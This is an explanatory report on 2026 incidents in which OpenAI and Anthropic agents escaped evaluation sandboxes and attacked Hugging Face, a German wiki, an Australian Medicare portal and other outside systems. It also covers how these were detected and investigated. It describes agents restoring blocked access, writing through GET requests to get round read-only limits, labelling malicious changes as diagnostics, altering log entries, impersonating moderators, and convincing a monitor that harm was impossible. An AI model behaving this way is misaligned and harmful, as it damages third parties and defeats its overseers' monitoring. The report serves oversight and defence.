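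Far more of the information existed but went unused. The transcripts recorded the attack in detail, but nobody was reading them. The team in May and the responders in June had each seen the message board, but neither observation reached the leaders who approved the restart in a form they understood. More logging would not have helped with that. The on-call staff on 27 June had most of the relevant facts but misjudged how serious they were.

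### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signs of trouble from routine activity in its security records. The company credits this system with exposing the attack by connecting several signals that each looked minor. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, similarly says that each of the early probes fell below the level at which staff would have escalated it.

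The alert did not reach people quickly enough. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the software connected the signals but failed to notify the on-call team, whereas noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of defence produced signals but nothing connected them and raised their priority. Hugging Face's first disclosure does not settle the question because it gives no time for the detection. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and one of the repairs listed in the disclosure is that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

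Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that companies often file blocked actions as information that needs no response. But an agent that fails can try again with almost no effort, so a long series of blocked attempts may be the best early evidence of an attack. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, two days before the intrusion.

Once Hugging Face knew about the intruder, it reconstructed the attack in unusual detail. Its technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would need almost four working weeks to read them all. Hugging Face gave the work to language models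 and reports that it took hours instead of days.

The investigators had logs from Hugging Face's own platform and from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They obtained the outside machine's logs while trying to stop the intrusion, and without them they would have known much less about what the agents did before 11 July, when the attack reached Hugging Face's servers. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the investigators deciphered most of them. The total of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the agents may have taken others.

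Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agent's actions failed. The investigators had to separate the few that mattered from thousands of dead ends and some decoys. One investigator, Adrien Carreira, noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This suggests that the agent did not set out to cause damage, which would have been hard to infer from a list of affected servers.

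Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety measures blocked much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Reuters' account and OpenAI's objection

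Reuters published much of the story before OpenAI released its findings. Its report, which The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cited unnamed sources who described an agent that tried to leave its test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face two days later. OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. By the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, that company had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were.

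OpenAI's technical report of 26 August confirms most of the chronology. It also corrects or complicates some details:

- Reuters described a single agent, whereas many agents took part.
- Reuters' sources mentioned notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. OpenAI describes messages between agents in different runs.
- Reuters reported that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and could not establish why they had looked. OpenAI attributes the search to the automatic alert of 19 July.
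- Reuters put the first communication between the companies about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a possible victim.

One of Reuters' sources also claimed that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of the models. OpenAI's report does not confirm this, but it does establish that the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. That is a different problem, because an agent could not have disconnected monitors that were not running.

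The spokeswoman may have had any of these points in mind, but none of them makes OpenAI's oversight look better. Reuters estimated that at least a week passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, while OpenAI's own dates put the first observation almost eight weeks before that realisation. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI's report largely omits this explanation.

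OpenAI published two assessments of the early signals on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying article, it changed "could" to "should". "Should" is fairer, given what the responders knew on 27 June.

### What OpenAI changed

| What went wrong | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| Security tools caught a port sweep and some account activity but missed much of what happened in between | A common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and system controls across all research environments |
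| Agents gained full control of machines on 9 July without setting off an alert | More sensors on the machines themselves, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them |
| No monitor read the transcripts of the evaluations | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Warnings did not reach the people who could act on them | Notice to security and research staff within 30 minutes, with a page at any hour for the gravest alerts |
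| On-call staff let the run continue | A pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| The message board fell between security and alignment teams | Written rules on which behaviour to escalate, who must respond and who may approve a restart |
| Responders took hours to begin stopping the runs | Tools that halt every run of a given evaluation, model or type of agent |

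The default pause is probably the most important change. On 27 June, responders needed a good enough reason to stop the evaluation, whereas the new rule stops it unless someone can show that the alert is false. The responders could not have shown this, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a port sweep inside a hacking test might not have qualified. The new list of behaviours that require escalation should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between runs.

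The pause still depends on people. OpenAI expects the responders to stop the activity, and it is developing a system that would end an evaluation if they fail to answer. Thirty minutes is short compared with the 14 days between the June alert and the intrusion. It is less short compared with the time the agents needed. They went from a first command on one Hugging Face server to control over parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, though a half-hour delay would still have left responders most of that time.

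The events of 19 July exposed a weakness in the sensors. Agents that can read a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with it, and a company that relies on one common system could lose all its monitoring at once. OpenAI seems aware of this and calls for several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. It also plans to have its own models attack the defences regularly to find gaps.

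Outsiders have had little chance to check the plan. Redwood Research and METR reviewed how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's investigation or its proposed remedies. The amount of activity to oversee is also growing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents now do over three times as much research as its human staff, measured in days of work.

### Would auto-review have caught it?

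OpenAI later ran auto-review, Codex's automatic check on agents' requests, on a set of transcripts from the intrusion. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs, the share of actions flagged or the number of false alarms.

The lack of data on false alarms matters a great deal here because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. A reviewer that objected to every attack would catch the intrusion but also interrupt the assigned work. OpenAI reports that the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests from customers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. This is limited reassurance, because the test called for much of that output. A useful reviewer would have to let an agent attack the program in its own sandbox and stop it when it turned to Hugging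 Face. A test on transcripts already known to be bad cannot show whether auto-review reliably makes that distinction.

A replay also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. In OpenAI's earlier study of ordinary coding work, the agent found another way in four of the seven cases where auto-review refused an action. The agents in July were exceptionally persistent and had restored both their internet access and their message board within days of losing them. A live reviewer might have stopped the first dangerous request and then faced dozens of variations, some of which it might have approved.

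Auto-review also does not normally check what happens inside the sandbox, and these agents escaped through a service they had permission to use. Whether the reviewer would have seen the decisive steps in time depends on which actions OpenAI submitted to it in the replay and whether a live system would have submitted the same ones.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its chain-of-thought monitoring, estimating that the system it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. If the deployed system benefited from that work, the estimate is weaker evidence of how well it would detect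 a new kind of attack.

Paging someone earlier might not have been enough either. Security staff had received one alert two weeks before the intrusion and another six days before it. They let the run continue after the first alert, and restarted the evaluations within two days of the second.

The agents' instructions may have mattered as much as the monitors. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that Codex customers get, which tell it to stay within bounds. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out classifiers that block hacking, since it was trying to measure how well the models hack. An instruction to leave other companies' systems alone would have interfered much less with that measurement.

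## Two reviews of agent transcripts

Nobody was reading the agents' transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had kept them, so people could later work out what the agents had done. Two reviews in the summer of 2026 used records of this kind. At OpenAI, outside investigators reconstructed an attack that was already public. Anthropic searched its own evaluation records for unnoticed attacks but missed one.

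### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they worked and where they may have gone wrong. Wijk and Cotra are METR staff, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Only the first visit was originally planned, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out in their drafts how much they might have missed.

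They took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. The credits paid for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the reading.

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. The questions included which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. The agreement didn't cover the first message boards in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. The review therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the earliest warning.

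OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe the gap, and they stated that it had not. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, so the public report paraphrases some of the others. Wijk and colleagues add that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The worry seems more likely to have softened the wording than to have changed the counts, but readers cannot check this.

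The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Reviewers can't tell from transcripts chosen this way how much of the attack is missing.

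The investigators could use the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete, because it was a separate record. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, and the copy contained 1.2 million entries that agents had written for each other. Most were fragments of files, and all the entries together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should contain the command that posted it. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI analyst search every transcript for each message's author.

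Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst traced only three of them to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search had overlooked, it concluded that the transcripts the investigators had used to write two drafts contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

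For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time the analyst traced 93 to the command that posted them and six only to an agent. It could not trace the last one. Most of the six were posted during periods missing from the transcripts, either because a transcript ended too soon or because the agent's environment had been reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of the missing period. One agent later noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

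Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity there. A sample of 100 supports these estimates only approximately. With one message untraced, agents outside the set could plausibly have written as much as 5% of the messages. The 93 traced commands are compatible with the transcripts containing from about 86% to 97% of the activity.

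The test would also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, because that agent would appear in neither the sample of messages nor the transcripts. The agents had other ways to communicate, including files they shared on outside services, but the investigators found signs that these accounted for a small part of the agents' communication.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so nobody could tell whether an agent had discovered a technique or copied it from another agent's message.

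The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by checking its computer's clock or loading a web page stamped with the current time. They assumed that every step between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and, 60 steps later, that it was 14:30, they would date the twentieth of those steps to 14:10.

To test this, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tended to occur close together, so most of the trials covered stretches where estimating was easy. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates agreed with them to within a few minutes. The chronology is probably good for most of the attack,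 but an error of several hours would be enough to make an agent that copied an idea look like the one that came up with it.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take more than 50 hours to read at 240 words a minute. At a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person over 30 working years to read.

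The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For every relevant passage, the model wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other copies studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read excerpts picked out by those copies and some passages chosen at random.

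The analysts made several kinds of mistake. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. A search for deception missed altered records that a later, more specific search found, and the later search also missed cases the investigators already knew about. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators ran out of time to use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

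Wijk and colleagues were probably most worried by mistakes that were sympathetic to the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

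GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the attacking models, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not see it lie in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests by agents. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators found no sign that any agent had managed to change an entry already recorded by 13 July. These findings are compatible because an entry can be false when it is recorded and never changed afterwards. A developer could therefore truthfully say that nobody had edited its official logs, and a monitor reading them could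 still be wrong about what had happened. The investigators admit that they might have missed a more skilful alteration.

### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began without a known attack to reconstruct. Anthropic started it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, to find out whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access.

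The fourth incident in the table, from January, came to light only in August.

| Model | What it did | Runs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | 4 | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, which ran on 15 real systems | 1 | July |
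| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real | 1 | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's systems after failing to abort its task | 1 | August |

All four incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents found in July dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without the review.

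The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but a second configuration error made the command fail. It then left the test environment, found a password for an outside machine and continued until it ran out of tokens.

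Anthropic says it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. Even a perfect reading of the 141,006 transcripts would have missed the January incident, so the error seems to have been in the list of what to examine.

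Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one minute each. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it.

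### How large a random sample would have to be

A company might hope to avoid all this by reading a random sample. That works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. Suppose that three of 141,000 transcripts contain an incident, and that the company reads a fraction f of them. Each of the three has a probability of 1 − f of being left out, so the probability of missing all of them is approximately

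(1 − f)³.

For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

The company would have to read 63% of the transcripts, or about 89,000.

Anthropic's three incidents actually involved six runs, which lowers the required sample to 39% of the transcripts, or about 55,000. But reviewers need to find all three incidents if each has a different victim. Two of the three appeared in only one run each, so a sample would need about 97.5% of the transcripts, or 137,000, for a 95% chance of including all three. A more practical sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six runs.

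These figures also assume that the reader recognises an incident on sight, which is optimistic for a transcript that records 30 hours of work.

### Estimating what a search misses

A targeted search focuses the reading on transcripts where incidents are likely. Claude almost certainly could not have attacked an outside company without an outside address appearing in the transcript, so it made sense to look for addresses first. But as with OpenAI's monitors, nobody reads what the first stage leaves out.

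Random spot checks are a weak test for such rare cases. If a sample of 1,000 transcripts that Anthropic's first stage did not flag contained no incidents, the true share could still plausibly be 0.3%, or about 1.4 million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts, though there is no reason to think the number is anywhere near that high.

A better method is to plant test cases. Suppose a company hides 50 invented incidents among its transcripts without telling the people who run the search, and the search finds 45. The search's estimated recall is 90%, although with only 50 cases the true figure could be from about 78% to 97%. If the same search finds nine real incidents, there are probably about ten in total.

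The estimate is reliable only if the planted cases resemble real incidents. People inventing incidents will probably think of obvious ones, with a clear attack and incriminating reasoning. Few would have invented a model that breaks its own target, tries to give up and, when it can't, attacks a stranger. METR's test with the 100 messages avoided this problem because the messages were real and the investigators knew from a separate record that they existed.

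A second search can do much the same when no such record is available. Suppose one search finds 40 incidents and another, run independently, finds 30, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second's 30, so its recall is about 80%. If its 40 incidents are 80% of the total, there are about 50. The two searches together found 46, which leaves about four that neither found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

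The two searches must not share weaknesses. If there are ten more incidents of a kind that neither search can recognise, the counts stay at 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate stays at 50. Searches that use similar models are likely to have this problem, as the two analysts' opinions of the malicious Hugging Face change suggest.

Anthropic's second search is weaker evidence than its size implies. It found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would find those four about once in 16 attempts. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it set up the search. Its best protection against repeating July's mistake was the breadth of the new search. Planting test cases only among the 141,006 transcripts it already knew to examine would not have exposed that mistake.

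### When the reviewer believes the model

Reviewers still have to interpret a transcript after they find it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped on its own.

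By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It had since tested those beliefs by *resampling*, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in the transcript, with some of the evidence changed, to see whether it acts differently.

Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single results from the run, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the transcript contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The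 internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the outcome that encouraged Anthropic in July may have been luck.

The same reasoning could mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts afterwards, including the chain of thought, to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed Mythos 5's, the one that concerns Anthropic most, because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and nothing it did could cause harm. A simple check of whether the package had appeared on the real PyPI would not have depended on the model's opinion.

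METR's investigators could not run experiments like these on OpenAI's research model, so their account of the agents' reasons depends more on what the agents wrote. They will have more freedom at Anthropic, which has agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check at least one of its interpretations. Until METR reports, the rest is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident as closely as the other three.

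### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI is now searching its records for other incidents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said it is difficult to get a clear picture from "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). According to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, the company expects the review to take months and has so far notified dozens of third parties.

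OpenAI told ITPro that it looks first at cases that affected a third party, in order of severity, and that it is also examining lesser abuse such as spam. It had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. This order makes sense for the people affected, who need to know soon. But failed attempts will probably be reviewed last, although they may be the earliest sign of what a model will later be able to do.

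Reports of the number of incidents differ enormously. A person briefed on the review told Reuters that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September. On 26 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, put the number under investigation in the tens of thousands. That figure covers OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers together. According to *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (Anews, 2026), it counts any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, from leaving a sandbox to trying to avoid a monitor. It includes failed attempts and behaviour in tests, including some tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm.

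This kind of count depends as much on how often the models run as on how they behave. If one run in a thousand contained a problematic step, the coding runs that OpenAI monitored internally would alone produce tens of thousands of incidents. The larger figure therefore roughly indicates how much the reviewers have to read, but it is a poor measure of how many people the agents have harmed.

One discovery from the review shows that a developer can confirm an incident and still be unable to notify the people affected. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users at unlisted addresses on image-hosting sites. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on data from users who have not opted out. Before training, it removes names, contact details and *metadata* (information about a file's origin). PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says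 Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not notify the users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from "reassociating" the images with their accounts.

OpenAI could thus establish that its agents had posted the images, and it got the hosting sites to remove most of them, but it could not notify the owners. It also could not ask them whether an image showed a real person or had been misused, which investigators would want to know to judge how serious the leak was. The owners are unlikely to discover the leak themselves, because the links were unlisted.

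The anonymisation also helped protect people by making it harder for anyone who came across one of the images to find out whose it was. A company could keep a separate key that links training data to accounts and use it only to notify people after a leak. It would then have to protect the key from its own agents, since agents at OpenAI had already read stored secrets in July.

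## Agent activity discovered outside the developer

People who run websites have their own servers' records but cannot search a developer's transcripts. Server records rarely show that a visitor is an AI agent, let alone whose agent it is. In June 2026, the moderator of DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming, spent evening after evening deleting messages from OpenAI's agents as spam. The same month, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and the agency that runs the portal did not notice until OpenAI wrote to the agency in September.

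### Spam on a German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. On 24 May, agents began posting lists of links there. The moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting them. From 16 June, the agents also wrote to each other, sharing answers to timed research questions and ways around their restrictions. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits over the next week.

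Business Today (2026) reports that over five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. On 19 June, an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Some agents impersonated the moderators.

The moderator took nine days to notice that somebody was misusing the site. Outside researchers established who was responsible, but not until August. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) identified about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki. They began with no particular site in mind. After the attack on Hugging Face, they wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the open web, so they considered how an agent might write on the internet if its developer allowed it only to read.

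Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit text with POST requests. A developer can try to make the web read-only for an agent by blocking POST requests. But some old website software also accepts edits through GET, so an agent can write on sites that use it by opening a specially composed address. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which software has this weakness. Its list included UseModWiki, and DseWiki appears to run on a version of that software.

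The agents came through commercial cloud services and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, so their network addresses revealed little about who was responsible. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the account names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Better evidence came from the addresses of the wiki's visitors, which the wiki published, an unusual practice. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped the next day and returned only briefly in July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses appeared. The end of a test could explain why the agents stopped, but not why so many visitors came to an obscure wiki four days later.

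OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. The researchers think OpenAI found the board in June. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Reuters' unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had learned of the incident only weeks before the 4 September report, that executives had kept quiet, and that legal advisers and others had resisted a closer investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

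Both dates could be right if the employees who visited the wiki in June did not tell the people Reuters' sources were referring to. OpenAI had the same problem with the message board on its own server. If the visitors on 26 June were staff, some OpenAI employees were looking at the wiki the day before their on-call colleagues let the agents using the server's message board continue.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him either, according to the report carried by Euronext.

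Von Arx and colleagues published the agents' posts for others to check. They left out nearly all human activity to protect privacy, so readers cannot tell from the dataset alone whether the researchers mistook some people for agents. The researchers could not see the agents' chains of thought or tell whether the research questions belonged to training or testing.

Other volunteers were finding new sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and Von Arx's group soon counted credible traces on 23 more. On one of these, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made nearly 30 edits (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Agents also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which left their database queries and somebody's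 access key in a log that anyone could read. The volunteers could find these traces because the agents had left them in public, so this kind of search would miss an agent that only reads a private file.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent ran commands on a government server. In an internal OpenAI test, the agent had to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where the government agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account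 or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the portal does not hold any.

| Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
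| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Some reports date the access to 18 June, which was the date in the United States at the time. Counting from that date to 10 September in Australia gives 84 days, but the actual interval was almost exactly 83.

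Reports also disagree about when OpenAI detected the access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spotted the activity in August, and the tabled documents support this. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. According to AI Central, OpenAI notified the authorities three months after detecting the access, which would mean that it noticed almost at once, but the three months probably run from the access itself.

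The company said it spent the second delay "validating and investigating the facts". Meanwhile, the flaw stayed open. For 34 days after OpenAI documented it, the portal's owner did not know about the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the email. Albanese criticised the use of this mailbox as well as the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

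The government's first account of the agents' other visits was too reassuring. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, as apparently "entirely normal". But Transluce, an independent AI oversight lab, reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to extract data from the institute, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the statistics site Data USA. AI Central dates this activity to March at the latest. A failed attempt to get private data may look like any other visit in a server's log, which could explain why the government's account differs from Transluce's.

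In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry. By then, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called the company's response "not good enough" and agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

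### The Indian advisory

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. AI developers had told the agency that during research and evaluations, their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) report that none of the organisations had detected this themselves, while Aryan's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that most had not.

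The agents had used credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. This helps explain why nobody noticed, since a server lets in anyone with a valid password and records the login as permitted.

The finding covers only the cases that developers discovered and disclosed. It leaves out any intrusion that an organisation caught without learning that the intruder was an AI agent. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its systems, but that one involved hundreds of agents attacking dozens of servers. An agent that opens a few files with a working password is much harder to spot.

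CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. OpenAI contacted Services Australia well within that time, but Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in its model had committed in January. A victim that kept logs for only 180 days would have deleted the relevant ones before Anthropic found the break-in.

### What each side can see

A web server usually records the time of a request, the network address it came from, the page requested and the *user-agent string*, a line in which the visiting program identifies itself. The program can put any text there. When Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's browsing agent, the string was that of an ordinary Chrome browser. The network address is harder to fake, but it identifies only the last machine to pass the request on. A rate such as 13,000 edits in a week suggests a program rather than a hobbyist, but it doesn't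 distinguish an AI agent from a simple spam program.

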